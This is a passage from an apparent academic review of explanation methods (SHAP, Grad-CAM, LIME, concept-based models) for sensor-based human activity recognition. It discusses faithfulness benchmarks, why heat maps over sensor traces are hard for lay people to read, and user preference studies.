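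One way to steady an explanation is to smooth it. Saleh and Tabatabaei (2026), in *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP*, trained a small LSTM to distinguish falls from other movements in the NTU body-joint data. It was 94.3 per cent accurate. Their method, T-SHAP, replaces each SHAP value with an average over neighbouring frames:

$$\tilde{\phi}_{i,t} = \frac{1}{2w+1}\sum_{k=t-w}^{t+w} \phi_{i,k}$$

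With $w = 2$, the average covers five frames. If a joint scores 1 in one frame and 0 in the frames around it, T-SHAP gives it 0.2 in each of five frames. This removes flicker but also lowers the scores of brief events, such as a foot slipping.

Saleh and Tabatabaei measured faithfulness by removing the top-ranked data and calculating a score from the drop in the model's confidence. T-SHAP scored 0.91, ordinary SHAP 0.89 and Grad-CAM 0.82, so the gain over SHAP is small. Averaging over three frames gave 0.85, worse than no smoothing, while averaging over seven gave 0.93. This is odd, because if smoothing only removed noise from the explanations, a little of it should not have made them less faithful.

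Some of the gain might come from how the test removes data. Smoothing gives neighbouring frames similar scores, so the software is more likely to remove a continuous stretch of movement. An LSTM may still work with scattered gaps but not when half a second is missing. The test also centres the body on the hip before replacing data with zeros, which moves a removed joint to the hip.

The evidence on stability is thinner. Saleh and Tabatabaei define a numerical measure of how much the scores change from frame to frame, but they report the comparison only in words, as "high" for T-SHAP, "medium" for SHAP and "low-medium" for Grad-CAM. A moving average should reduce these changes whether or not it improves the explanation.

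The comparison with Grad-CAM is also hard to interpret. The researchers applied Grad-CAM to a convolutional network instead of the LSTM, yet they say that all methods explained identical model predictions. The score of 0.82 may partly reflect the different network. This study ranks SHAP above Grad-CAM, but *Choose Your Explanation*, which also used recordings from the NTU collection, ranks Grad-CAM higher. The two studies used different networks and tests, so neither shows which method is more faithful in general.

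### Benchmarks and the choice of perturbation

Larger benchmarks on time series have not found an overall winner either. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) compared nine methods, including Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, in 729 experiments. The datasets ranged from electrical devices to arm and hand signals. Results from the six kinds of test were largely unrelated, so a good score on one did little to predict scores on the others.

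In faithfulness tests by Löffler and colleagues, Grad-CAM was the best method when the software replaced individual high-scoring readings, but did comparatively poorly when it replaced a continuous stretch around the highest score. The second result is surprising because Grad-CAM highlights broad bands, but that test relies on the important evidence being in one place. If a model recognises walking from four separate footfalls, replacing the stretch around one leaves the other three intact. Löffler and colleagues warn that a faithfulness test tends to favour methods whose calculations resemble its own.

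In another test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random values, one layer at a time. An explanation that depends on what the network learned should then change. Kernel SHAP's explanations did change, but Guided Grad-CAM, a more detailed variant of Grad-CAM, often produced much the same map as before. A user could find such a map convincing simply because it traces visible features of the signal, such as its peaks.

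In other tests, Grad-CAM distinguished best between the most and least likely classes, and both Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP were fairly robust to noise. Kernel SHAP's maps varied a lot between examples of the same class, which Löffler and colleagues think is because it treats each reading independently.

Baer and colleagues show how much test results can depend on the replacement value alone. They compared five attribution methods with six types of replacement on four datasets. The table gives average degradation scores for one network on Wafer, a set of sensor recordings from chip manufacturing. Gradient SHAP is a version of SHAP that uses gradients, SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input, and occlusion covers parts of the signal and measures the effect.

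| Attribution method | Replaced with random noise | Replaced with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient SHAP | 0.177 | 0.050 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.119 | 0.044 |
| Plain gradients | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.098 | 0.079 |
| Occlusion | −0.204 | 0.278 |

Occlusion ranks last with noise and first with zeros, while Gradient SHAP drops from first to third. The explanations and the network were the same in both columns, so a study that reported only one replacement could name a different "best" method depending on which it used. The differences were smaller for other combinations of network and dataset, and zeros often gave results close to those from a local average.

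Average scores can also hide differences between classes. On FordB, a dataset of engine recordings, replacing data had a clear effect for one class and almost none for the other. Baer and colleagues suggest that networks learn to associate certain replacement values with certain classes. Something similar could easily happen in activity recognition if zeros in the gyroscope channels look like stillness. Replacing data with zeros would lower the model's confidence for a "walking" window but might raise it for a "sitting" window. The test would then give the sitting explanation a bad score even if it was correct.

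Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from an explanation method's average score when its results differ between classes. If a method scores 1 for one class and 0 for the other, its average and penalty are both 0.5, which leaves zero. The penalty makes uneven results visible, but it can't show whether the explanations or the replacements caused them.

Researchers can use artificial data to check the tests themselves. In a second study, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), Baer, Grau and colleagues hid a pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, in random noise and made it larger or longer in one class than in the other. They trained two kinds of network on eight such datasets, then scored three attribution methods on whether they highlighted the hidden pattern and, separately, with a perturbation test.

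The two scores often contradicted each other. In seven of eight datasets, explanations located the pattern better for the class with the larger or longer pattern, but in six of eight they scored better on the perturbation test for the other class. For individual examples, the average correlation between the scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.291. Passing the perturbation test was therefore at best weak evidence that an explanation had found the pattern.

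The perturbation test may still have been right, because the researchers knew where the pattern was but not which part of it the network used. If a signal jumps to a higher level for two seconds, a network could recognise the class from the jump alone. A faithful map would then highlight only the edge and get a low score for missing the rest. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for creating such datasets, acknowledges the same criticism, that artificial data may not reflect what the model has learned. The problem would be worse with real movement, because nobody can mark the "correct" part of a step in advance.

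### What to infer when two methods disagree

If SHAP highlights the shoulders and Grad-CAM the left leg, both may be right, because they measure different things. The shoulders may be what distinguishes the recording from the background data, while the left leg produces the strongest supporting signal late in the network. Different explanations also don't mean that the model's label is wrong. In *Choose Your Explanation*, the two methods gave different explanations for actions that the model usually recognised.

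The paper suggests using the two together, with SHAP giving the "why" and Grad-CAM the "where", but this overstates what SHAP shows. A high score for knee acceleration identifies the data that raised the prediction, but it doesn't explain why a particular acceleration should indicate cerebral palsy.

Agreement between explanation methods is more useful when the methods work differently. SHAP and one version of Grad-CAM both ranked an infant's knees highest, which was some reason to look at the knees. Agreement between CAM and Grad-CAM would have meant little, because the two can amount to the same calculation. Even different methods can miss the same thing, as when two rankings both missed the ankle magnetometer in the MHEALTH data.

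If one map highlights the knees and the other the head, a developer can slow each by a realistic amount, do the same to random groups of the same number of joints, and see which change affects the prediction most. A carer can't run this test. If the system shows both maps, the carer has no basis for choosing between them, and averaging them would produce a score with no clear meaning. If it shows only one, the carer won't know that another method would have highlighted a different body part. In either case, the carer can't safely conclude that the highlighted body part causes the person's problem.

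### Why a faithful explanation may still be misunderstood

These tests involve no people. The software reads a list of importance scores, alters the data and records the model's output. The results don't depend on whether the scores are displayed as a colour map, a bar chart or 768 numbers in a spreadsheet. If a designer reversed the colour scale so that red meant "unimportant", every faithfulness and stability result would stay the same, but anyone who expected red to mean "important" would read the map backwards.

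Selvaraju and colleagues write that a more faithful visualisation is typically less interpretable. A model may combine small pieces of evidence from many channels, and an accurate map of them would be scattered and faint. Grad-CAM's broad bands are easier to read, but they leave out much of that detail. In the original image experiments, Grad-CAM's maps had a rank correlation of only 0.254 with maps made by covering parts of each picture and measuring the change in the model's score, compared with 0.208 for CAM.

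Designers of clinical displays recognise that raw scores are a problem. In the later infant study, Pellano and colleagues converted them into four colours, from green for a very low contribution to cerebral palsy risk to red for a very high one. T-SHAP outputs scores for joints and frames. Saleh and Tabatabaei suggest that it could tell a care worker whether a risk comes from weak legs, poor posture or a sudden shift in balance. But a high score for the knee could accompany weakness, a stumble or an ordinary bend, and a faithfulness score of 0.91 doesn't show which of these a care worker would infer.

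## Theoretical arguments: why a sensor heat map is hard for a lay person to read

There are five theoretical reasons to expect people without machine-learning training to struggle with even a faithful heat map over sensor data. Each implies a prediction about readers that an experiment could contradict.

### A highlighted photograph and a highlighted trace

If a heat map over a photograph of a dog highlights an ear, the viewer recognises it and can judge at once whether it is a sensible reason for the label "dog". Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) point out in *Time series saliency maps* that pixels and words often correspond to units people recognise, while neighbouring points in a time series need not form any coherent unit.

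The map might instead highlight a third of a second on the y-axis of a wrist accelerometer, where the reading jumps and falls back. That could be a footfall, a knock against a table or a hand reaching for a cup, and the viewer has nothing to check the highlight against. Jeyakumar and colleagues add that the difficulty grows when several kinds of sensor appear together. They extend the argument to counterfactual explanations, which show a slightly altered input that would have changed the label. A viewer who can't read the original trace would have the same problem with the altered one.

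*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues, 2019) states that even domain experts can hardly interpret raw time series. The paper gives this claim as a reason for evaluating attributions by computer, but does not test it. Its ten datasets included earthquakes, strawberries and heartbeats, but none recorded everyday activities.

The argument would be seriously weakened if lay people could name the movement that a highlighted part of a trace records, or if they predicted the model's label for new windows more accurately after seeing highlighted traces than after seeing plain ones.

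### The place without the pattern

Even someone who can read the sensor trace may not learn from a heat map what the model detected. Kechris and colleagues show this with a network simple enough for them to know exactly how it works. Its input is a pure wave with a frequency of about 1 Hz (one cycle per second) or about 4 Hz. It has two filters, one that passes only waves slower than 2.5 Hz and one that passes only faster waves. The network averages each filter's positive output over the window and chooses the class whose filter has the larger average. A complete explanation would be "the wave is slow" or "the wave is fast".

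When Integrated Gradients was applied to the time points of a slow wave and a fast wave, the heat map highlighted points at regular intervals. A reader can't tell from this whether the height, steepness or spacing of the peaks determined the label. When the scores were computed for frequencies instead, all the importance went to 1 Hz for the slow wave and 4 Hz for the fast one.

This didn't require a new network. If a transform $T$ turns the window $x$ into frequency components $z = T(x)$, and $T^{-1}$ turns them back into a signal, then

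$$f(x) = f\bigl(T^{-1}(z)\bigr)$$

and the software can attribute the same output to the components of $z$. Both sets of scores have the same total.

Walking and running differ in a similar way. A time map of a run might highlight every footfall when the pace was what mattered, and a carer could understand "about three steps a second" without seeing any trace. But a frequency map would be a poor choice for a fall, which is a single event with no rhythm.

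Heat maps on photographs are also somewhat ambiguous. A highlighted ear doesn't show whether its shape or its colour mattered, but the viewer can at least list the possibilities. For sensor data, the method in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* links each segment to a learned prototype, and X-CHAR uses named steps. *Predictive Surprise* warns that a prototype may reflect a sensor artefact as readily as a real physiological event.

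Researchers could test this argument by showing people a time map and asking what would happen to the label if the same movement were slower. If most people answered correctly, they would have worked out the pattern from its position, and the argument would fail.

### Why stairs and not walking?

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. One of the main findings is that people ask why something happened instead of something else, and rarely just why it happened. Miller calls the alternative the foil. If a program labels a picture "beetle" and the user expected "spider", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs, without mentioning its eyes or wings.

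A carer who asks "why sleeping?" may mean "why sleeping and not watching television?" Miller cites Lim and Dey's user studies of context-aware applications, which respond to a user's situation. Participants in those studies often asked "why not" questions. The studies are closer to activity recognition than most of the literature in Miller's survey, which concerns everyday events and human behaviour.

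SHAP instead compares the model's output, f(x), with its average output, E(f(x)). *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the scores as answers to "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" and points out that there may be no actual case with the average output, so nobody would have expected it. For example, an average probability of 0.20 for "walking" doesn't correspond to anything a person could be doing.

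For example, a small invented model gives "climbing stairs" a probability of 0.80 if a window contains both regular steps and a strong upward push, 0.10 if it contains only one, and 0 if it contains neither. The table gives the SHAP values for a window that contains both.

| Background data | Starting value | Regular steps | Upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting (neither feature) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
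| Level walking (steps only) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Half sitting, half walking | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

Someone who expected "walking" needs the second row, which gives all the credit to the upward push. The third row is the average of the other two. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows that, in general, interventional SHAP scores against a mixed background are averages of the scores against each reference in it. The mixed background in the third row gives the steps a score of 0.20, even though they do nothing to separate stairs from walking.

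Merrick and Taly therefore recommend choosing the references to suit the question, as does *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021). This allows several kinds of contrast. Miller reports a classification by Van Bouwel and Weber that includes comparisons between two objects and between two times. If a system labelled someone "watching television" at one o'clock and "sleeping" at two, the earlier window could serve as the reference for the later one.

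Grad-CAM also has contrastive versions. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapted it to answer "Why P, rather than Q?" questions about images, and *DiffGradCAM* (2025) starts from the difference between class scores. With more than two classes, DiffGradCAM can subtract either the average of the other scores or a combination weighted toward the highest of them. For "climbing stairs", the weighted combination seems the better choice, because the average would include lying down, which nobody would mistake for climbing stairs. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) divides the difference between two scores among learned concepts, which also addresses the missing pattern.

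Finding out what the user expected is harder. Miller notes that people often leave the foil, the alternative they have in mind, unsaid and that asking for it may not be feasible. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that the foil should represent the user's own reasoning. An activity app could let the user tap the label they expected, though this would be awkward for a carer with no particular alternative in mind.

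Van Bouwel and Weber think that some why-questions, especially those asked from curiosity, are plain requests for the causes of a fact rather than contrastive questions. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher Ruben doubted whether causal explanations are always contrastive and thought traditional theories could handle those that are. In practice, the mismatch would matter little for a carer if people caught wrong labels just as often with ordinary SHAP scores as with contrastive scores computed against the activity they expected.

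### A million scores for half an hour

The half hour of cooking mentioned earlier lasts 1,800 seconds. With 2.56-second windows that start every 1.28 seconds, the exact number of complete windows is

$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{1800 - 2.56}{1.28} \right\rfloor + 1 = 1405$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. One six-channel map per window produces 1,405 × 768 = 1,079,040 scores. The recording itself has only 540,000 readings, but the overlap gives nearly every one of them two scores. A person who spent five seconds on each map would need almost two hours to look through them all.

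Miller finds that people usually pick out one or two causes and don't expect a complete list. Scoring larger units helps, but even one score per channel would leave 8,430 scores for the half hour. Schlegel and colleagues describe long time series as a significant challenge for heat maps.

The maps are hard to simplify by averaging. A window can begin at any point in a stride, so averaging them position by position would mix footfalls with leg swings. An average for each channel would still be meaningful, but it would not show when the important movement happened. Some systems therefore explain longer stretches of time, as DeXAR++ does by grouping windows.

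The number of heat maps a person has to read depends on the question. A fall, or a false report of one, fits into one or two windows, so there are only one or two maps to read. For long activities, the argument that a sequence of maps is hard to read would be wrong if people could explain why a system recorded "cooking" and not "cleaning" as accurately from the full sequence as from a short summary.

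### Colours, signs and baselines

The colours in a heat map have no natural connection to movement, so people have to learn what they stand for. *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations* (Schlegel and Keim, 2021) reviews displays that use different conventions. One shows high scores in red, another shows them in purple, and a third uses black for zero.

The layouts also make heat maps harder to read. One display draws a coloured circle at each reading, so later circles can cover earlier ones. Another colours the line, which can make parts of the signal hard to see. A third removes the signal and leaves only coloured rectangles. Schlegel and Keim say that non-experts need more time to understand a line plot drawn over a heat map, but give no measurements.

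Signs invite a different mistake. If a score is positive, a reader may assume that more of the same would raise the prediction further. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives a counterexample with one input, which averages 0 and has a variance of 1:

$$f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$$

The average output is 0. For a person with $x = 1$ the output is 2, so the SHAP value is +2. But 2 is the maximum output, and raising $x$ to 2 would lower the output to 1. In the same way, a positive score for a brisk pace doesn't mean that a faster pace would raise the model's output for walking, since the model might classify the faster pace as running.

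The baseline is harder still to convey because nothing on the screen represents it. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) argues that changing the background data changes the value being estimated, not just the accuracy of the estimate, even when the choice is between a random sample of the training data and its cluster centres. A caption such as "compared with 100 windows from other people" would help a little, but the user would also need to know what those people were doing.

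Designers in other fields have tried to reduce this burden. *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing* (2025) assumes that factory operators can't directly interpret raw Shapley values. Its display adds up the values for each phase of a machine's force curve and colours that part of the curve. Walking also has phases, as each foot lands and swings forward, so a similar display might suit a physiotherapist. A display for tidying a room would be much harder to design.

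This argument would be wrong if untrained people read the colours and signs correctly without help. If they made mistakes that a one-minute tutorial removed, the argument would hold for current displays, but the problem would be easy to fix.

### Faults of the method and faults of the display

The remedies differ because some of these difficulties come from the scores and others from how a designer presents them.

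| Difficulty | Would a better display of the same scores help? | Would different scores help? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar trace | Partly, for example with a video beside it | Partly, if they describe named movements |
| Missing pattern | No | Yes, for frequencies or concepts |
| Wrong comparison | No, though a caption could state the comparison | Yes, with other background data or a difference between two activities |
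| Too many scores | Partly, by hiding the small ones | Yes, with one score for a longer stretch |
| Unexplained colours, signs and baselines | Yes, with a legend and practice | Only partly, because any scores need a key |

Changing the scores does not always require replacing SHAP or Grad-CAM. In the stairs example, only the background data changed. Describing scores in text can remove the need for a colour scale, but a sentence based on a time map still leaves out the pattern unless the software gets that information from another source.

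Schlegel and Keim note that attribution methods sometimes give one time point a high score and its neighbour almost none. Experts and non-experts both find this hard to understand because they expect a model to learn patterns, not isolated points. Drawing a smooth band over the scores would make the map look more sensible without making the scores more meaningful. Schlegel and Keim also describe a design by Mujkanovic and colleagues that draws a coloured tube around the signal, with the tube wider where the scores are higher. This directs attention to the important parts while keeping the weaker evidence visible.

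An experiment could separate the two kinds of fault by comparing ordinary SHAP scores with contrastive ones, showing each set both as a bare heat map and with a legend and video. If the legend and video helped equally with both sets, the fault would be in the display. If people still couldn't explain a wrong label until they saw the contrastive scores, the fault would be that the ordinary scores didn't explain what people needed to know.

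### Could training or expertise solve the problem?

Training can teach people what red means and what a negative score is, but it can't supply information that the scores leave out, such as the frequency in the two-wave example. Some people also get more practice than others. A developer may look at hundreds of maps in a week, while a family carer might see one after an occasional alert.

Heat maps suit clinicians better than lay people, at least when the clinicians know the signal. *XAI Methods for Neural Time Series Classification* (Šimić, Sabol and Veas, 2020) describes a network that classified single-channel heart traces and used class activation maps to highlight the parts that mattered. A cardiologist can name the waves in a heart trace and knows what causes them, so a highlighted wave is much like a highlighted ear in a photograph. Few clinicians have similar experience with raw data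 from a wrist gyroscope.

Medical expertise doesn't help people understand every kind of feature. *SigTime* (2025) reports that an earlier model gave acceptable predictions of preterm birth, but experts at a university health centre found its statistical features too abstract to understand intuitively. This comes from a design project that interviewed two experts, and it concerned summary statistics instead of heat maps. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a clinician will understand "dominant frequency" or "kurtosis" just because the data are medical.

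A more basic reply is that attribution was never meant for lay people. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* says that people mainly use Shapley explanations to decide whether a model's behaviour is acceptable, during development or when making a decision. None of the five arguments shows that SHAP or Grad-CAM is a bad tool for an engineer looking for a faulty sensor. This reply defends the methods, but not a product that shows their raw output to a carer. Miller warns that the experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what lay users will find useful.

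The explanation a lay person needs also depends on what they already know. Šimić and colleagues, following Selvaraju and colleagues, say that explanations can help find errors when a model is worse than a person, build trust when the two are equally good, and teach when the model is better. Someone wearing a watch usually knows whether they have just climbed the stairs, so they can spot a wrong label without an explanation and may only want to know what caused it. A carer in another town doesn't know, so they have to use the explanation to decide whether to believe the label.

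## Preference studies: which explanations lay people choose and rate highly

Between 2021 and 2023, three research groups showed lay people several explanations for activity recognition and asked which they liked. Most of the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay. Grad-CAM came last or close to last in the studies by the two groups that tested it, and SHAP did well in the one study that included it. But nobody showed both methods to the same people, and the groups differed in their sensors, their displays and the explanations they showed.

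### Named steps or a highlighted signal?

X-CHAR, the model that flags a restroom visit without handwashing, explains an activity as a sequence of simple actions, which Jeyakumar and colleagues call concepts. Its first layers process each sensor channel separately and then combine the channels. A bidirectional LSTM then gives each concept a probability at each moment, and the last layers use those probabilities to classify the whole activity.

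Training such a model would normally require someone to mark the second at which each action starts and ends. X-CHAR needs only the order of the actions. Its training procedure, connectionist temporal classification, adds up the probabilities of all the ways in which a sequence of concepts $C$ could fit a recording $X$ with $T$ time steps:

$$p(C \mid X) = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}(C)} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(a_t \mid X)$$

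Each alignment $a$ in the set $\mathcal{A}(C)$ assigns every time step either a concept or a blank, for moments with no relevant action. With three time steps, the sequence "wash hands, exit" has five alignments. Either action can last two steps, or each can last one step with a blank before, between or after them. Once the model is trained, software searches for the most probable sequence, merges repeats and deletes the blanks.

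The user sees the named actions marked on the sensor trace, along with a contrasting example. The software chooses this example from training recordings with a different label, picking the one whose action sequence needs the fewest edits to match. Inserting, deleting or replacing an action counts as one edit, as does swapping two neighbouring actions. For example, inserting "wash hands" might be enough to turn an unhygienic restroom visit into a hygienic one. This partly provides the contrast that Miller says people want, but the nearest alternative may not be the one the user expected.

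The sequence shown on the screen is closer to the model's own workings than a post-hoc heat map is. However, the model's last layers receive the probabilities of all the concepts at every moment, so they could use information that the sequence omits, such as how long an action lasted.

Jeyakumar and colleagues ran three online studies, each using a different dataset, with 75 participants in total. The first dataset contained nurses' accelerometer data. The second, Opportunity, used five body-worn inertial units to record routines such as making a sandwich. The third consisted of sound recordings of restaurant activities, so not all the results concern motion sensors.

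Each survey had 12 questions. Each question showed the model's label for a randomly chosen recording and explanations from two methods, and participants picked the explanation that was easier to understand and explained the label better. This produced 900 answers per dataset.

The first part compared X-CHAR with two methods that display the raw signal, Grad-CAM heat maps and ExMatchina. ExMatchina shows the training recordings that produce the most similar activity inside the network, and the user has to work out what they have in common. The second part compared X-CHAR with other methods that name actions. The table shows how often people chose X-CHAR when it was one of the two options, and how accurately it identified the actions.

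| Dataset | Chosen over raw-signal explanations | Chosen over other named-action explanations | Accuracy of X-CHAR's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing (accelerometer) | 76.9% | 84.8% | 89% |
| Opportunity (inertial units) | 88.4% | 75.6% | 67% |
| Restaurant (sound) | 71.8% | 82.5% | 97% |

If two explanations were equally popular, each would get 50 per cent of the choices. Grad-CAM was the least popular of the raw-signal methods, which fits the argument that highlighting part of a trace doesn't help people who can't read the trace.

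People preferred X-CHAR to raw signals most strongly on the Opportunity dataset, where the actions it listed were least accurate. The survey showed them a label and two explanations but nothing to check the actions against, so they could easily have preferred a clear list with mistakes to a faithful heat map that was hard to read.

Jeyakumar and colleagues also observed that people favoured named actions more when there were more sensor channels. The three datasets fit this pattern, but they also differ in many other ways, so the number of channels may not be the reason.

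The comparison with Grad-CAM was uneven because X-CHAR had learned the names of the actions from labelled training data, whereas Grad-CAM explained a version of the network without the concept layer, so its explanations contained no names. The result is good evidence that people would rather read "oral care" than look at a coloured acceleration trace, but it is little evidence of whether Grad-CAM had highlighted the wrong moments.

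The second part of the study was fairer in this respect, because all the methods named actions. X-CHAR was still the most popular, followed by DeXAR. The two least popular methods were a model that lists actions without their order, and AROMA, which labels each fixed segment of the recording separately and makes many mistakes at transitions between actions.

People's preference for an explanation also depends on the alternatives offered. Jeyakumar (2022) reports in *Robust and Interpretable Predictions for Multimodal Sensor Systems* that explanation by examples was the most popular method in an earlier Mechanical Turk study of images, text and heart traces. In the X-CHAR study, examples came second to named actions. Someone who read only the earlier result might have built a display of similar acceleration traces, when most people would have preferred a list of actions.

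### Household events as pictures and sentences

*DeXAR* (Arrotta, Civitarese and Bettini, 2022) uses a different method to produce explanations in words. It first converts sensor readings into states, such as "sitting on a dining chair" or "in the kitchen". It then draws a picture in which each row is a state, each column is one second, and a white cell means the state held at that time. A few extra cells record what the person did earlier. An image network classifies the picture, an explanation method scores its cells, and software turns the high-scoring cells into a sentence. For example, someone might read that Anna was cooking because she was in the kitchen and the stove was on.

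The researchers tried three ways of scoring the cells. The first was Grad-CAM. The second was LIME, which alters the picture many times, runs the network on each version and fits a simple model to the outputs. The third used a network that learns prototypes, or typical patterns for each activity, and compares each new picture with them. The prototype method needs a purpose-built network, so it is not post-hoc in the way the other two are.

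In *Using Large Language Models to Compare Explainable Models* (Fiori, Civitarese and Bettini, 2024), 84 people rated explanations, written as sentences, for 34 windows from the MARBLE dataset, and 63 rated explanations for 27 windows from the Milan home in the CASAS collection. The scale ran from 1, "absolutely not satisfying", to 5, "completely satisfying". Prototypes got the highest ratings on both datasets and Grad-CAM the lowest. Language models asked to judge the same explanations mostly ranked the methods in the same order.

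The original DeXAR explained one short window at a time. Half an hour of cooking would produce 558 explanations with the 16-second windows and 80 per cent overlap that DeXAR++ uses. Arrotta, Civitarese and colleagues introduced DeXAR++ in *Explaining Human Activities Instances Using Deep Learning Classifiers* (2022) to reduce these to one. It groups consecutive windows that have the same label and discards groups with too few confident predictions. It then aligns the heat maps in time, keeps the highest score that each state received at each second, and sets scores below a threshold to zero.

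Unlike plain averaging, this works for long activities because each row has a fixed meaning and the software can match the seconds exactly. However, a state enters the summary if it scores high in just one window, so a single odd heat map can cause the user to be shown an irrelevant event.

DeXAR++ shows a sentence with a simple chart of when each important state occurred, because a sentence can be ambiguous about timing. For example, "She was in the kitchen and the television was on" doesn't make clear whether the two overlapped.

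The team recruited about 600 people for the user study and kept 121, using attention questions to remove bots and people who answered at random. Only 44 per cent correctly answered one question about the aim of the study. Some of those who got it wrong may have been paying attention but found the task confusing, so the remaining 121 may be better at following written explanations than the average carer.

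Each participant rated explanations from all three methods for 13 activities without knowing which method had produced each one. Prototypes again got the highest ratings, and Grad-CAM generally got the lowest. Ratings for DeXAR++ looked higher than those for DeXAR, but Arrotta and colleagues point out that different people took part in the two studies, so the improvement still needs confirmation.

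Grad-CAM probably did poorly here because of the events it selected. An unreadable trace can't be the reason, because all three methods used the same kind of sentence and chart. Grad-CAM's coarse map spills over into neighbouring areas. In a photograph, the spillover tends to land on another part of the same object, but in DeXAR's pictures the neighbouring row might be an unrelated state, which the sentence would then mention. Nobody tested this explanation, and part of the difference could come from the separate network that the prototype method requires.

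Participants never saw the prototypes. The researchers had adapted the prototype method to produce a heat map, like the other two methods, and the software then put that heat map into words. The high ratings are therefore not evidence that people like comparing their data with typical examples.

### A sensible explanation for a wrong label

Arrotta and colleagues also scored the explanations automatically for common sense, using logical rules they wrote to specify which states and earlier activities help to explain each activity. For instance, a television that is on helps to explain "watching television" but not "preparing a cold meal", even though the television can be on while someone prepares a meal.

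Let $F$ be the set of states and earlier activities in the explanation, and let $r_f$ be the highest importance that item $f$ receives. The score for activity $A$ is

$$\text{score}(F, A) = \frac{\sum_{f \in F} s_f\, r_f}{\sum_{f \in F} r_f}$$

where $s_f$ is $+1$ if the rules accept $f$ as part of an explanation of $A$, and $-1$ if they don't. An empty explanation scores −1. Suppose an explanation of "cooking" gives 0.9 to being in the kitchen, 0.8 to the stove and 0.5 to the television. The score is $(0.9 + 0.8 - 0.5)/2.2 = 0.55$, or about 0.77 after rescaling to run from 0 to 1.

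The rescaled scores for DeXAR++ followed the same order as people's ratings:

| Method | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| LIME | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Arrotta and colleagues conclude that the score correctly estimates how people perceive explanations. They may be right, but two unrelated rankings of only three methods would match by chance one time in six.

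The right-hand column, which covers wrong predictions, matters more to a carer. The prototype explanations still scored 0.91 there, so they usually gave sensible reasons for a false label. This could happen when two activities share features. Clearing the table and setting it, for example, both involve the kitchen, the dining room and busy hands. If a model confuses the two, an explanation that lists these facts will suit the wrong label almost as well as the right one.

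Only LIME's explanations became much less sensible when the prediction was wrong, dropping from 0.88 to 0.60. That might alert an attentive user, whereas the drop from 0.97 to 0.91 for prototypes probably wouldn't. The explanations people liked best could therefore be worse at revealing errors than those they liked less. The user study couldn't test this because participants saw only correct predictions.

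Arrotta and colleagues take the lower scores for wrong predictions as a sign that the score works, but in their results for the original DeXAR, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher on misclassified windows (0.67) than on correctly classified ones (0.64). The score measures plausibility, and a model can make a mistake for reasons that look plausible.

The threshold also has a large effect on the score. With prototypes, the overall score was 0.81 when the software kept every item with any importance, 0.96 with a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5, and 0.83 with 0.9. This range is about as wide as the gap between prototypes and Grad-CAM. A designer can apparently make an explanation look much more sensible by hiding the weaker evidence, without changing the model or the attribution method.

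The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations based on rules or examples often made people rely more on a model's predictions, even when the predictions were wrong. This is another reason for caution about popular explanations. The finding applies only loosely to DeXAR++, whose users read sentences and saw no examples, but Arrotta and colleagues also name over-reliance as a problem for future work.

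### Does an explanation beat a bare label?

Das and colleagues asked whether people want an explanation at all. They also used the Milan home, with its 28 motion sensors, three door sensors and two temperature sensors. An LSTM classified half-hour stretches of data into ten activities. They then used four methods to select up to three sensor events that best explained each label, and a template to turn these into a sentence.

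The methods were SHAP, LIME, Anchors and the team's own LIME+. Anchors searches for an "if-then" rule that is enough to produce the same label in nearly all altered versions of the input. The team developed LIME+ after noticing that LIME often gave the same sensor high scores for many minutes in a row, but its explanations included only single moments. LIME+ explanations include how long each sensor mattered. For example, one might describe two minutes of movement around the shower area, where a LIME explanation would include only one movement at 15:24.

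The sentences differed in content as well as style. LIME's explanations often cited temperatures. One, for "cooking", mentioned a warm reading near the kitchen and then two moderate readings near the bathroom. Explanations from SHAP and Anchors relied more on movement. They also cited its absence, which explanations from the two LIME methods never did.

Before the user study, Das and colleagues checked whether the explanations made sense. For each activity they listed the sensors close to where it normally takes place, and an explanation passed if it mentioned at least one of them. SHAP's explanations passed 92.2 per cent of the time, Anchors' 87.4 per cent and LIME's 64.1 per cent. In the 2021 version of the paper, the researchers call this "accuracy", but explain that they mean whether an explanation is sensible or credible.

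The rule is lenient for some activities. Seven of the 33 sensors count for cooking, so three different sensors picked at random would pass 52 per cent of the time. Only one counts for work, so the figure there would be 9 per cent.

In other cases the rule is too strict. According to one SHAP explanation, the resident was asleep because, in the middle of the night, the pantry door was closed and nobody was moving near the fridge. The explanation failed because it mentioned no bedroom sensor, but a quiet kitchen at that hour is reasonable evidence of sleep, and the model may well have used it. In the 2023 revision, Das and colleagues had machine-learning experts judge the explanations, and SHAP's success rate was again 92 per cent. This strengthens the evidence that SHAP's explanations are plausible, but it still doesn't test whether they are faithful to the model.

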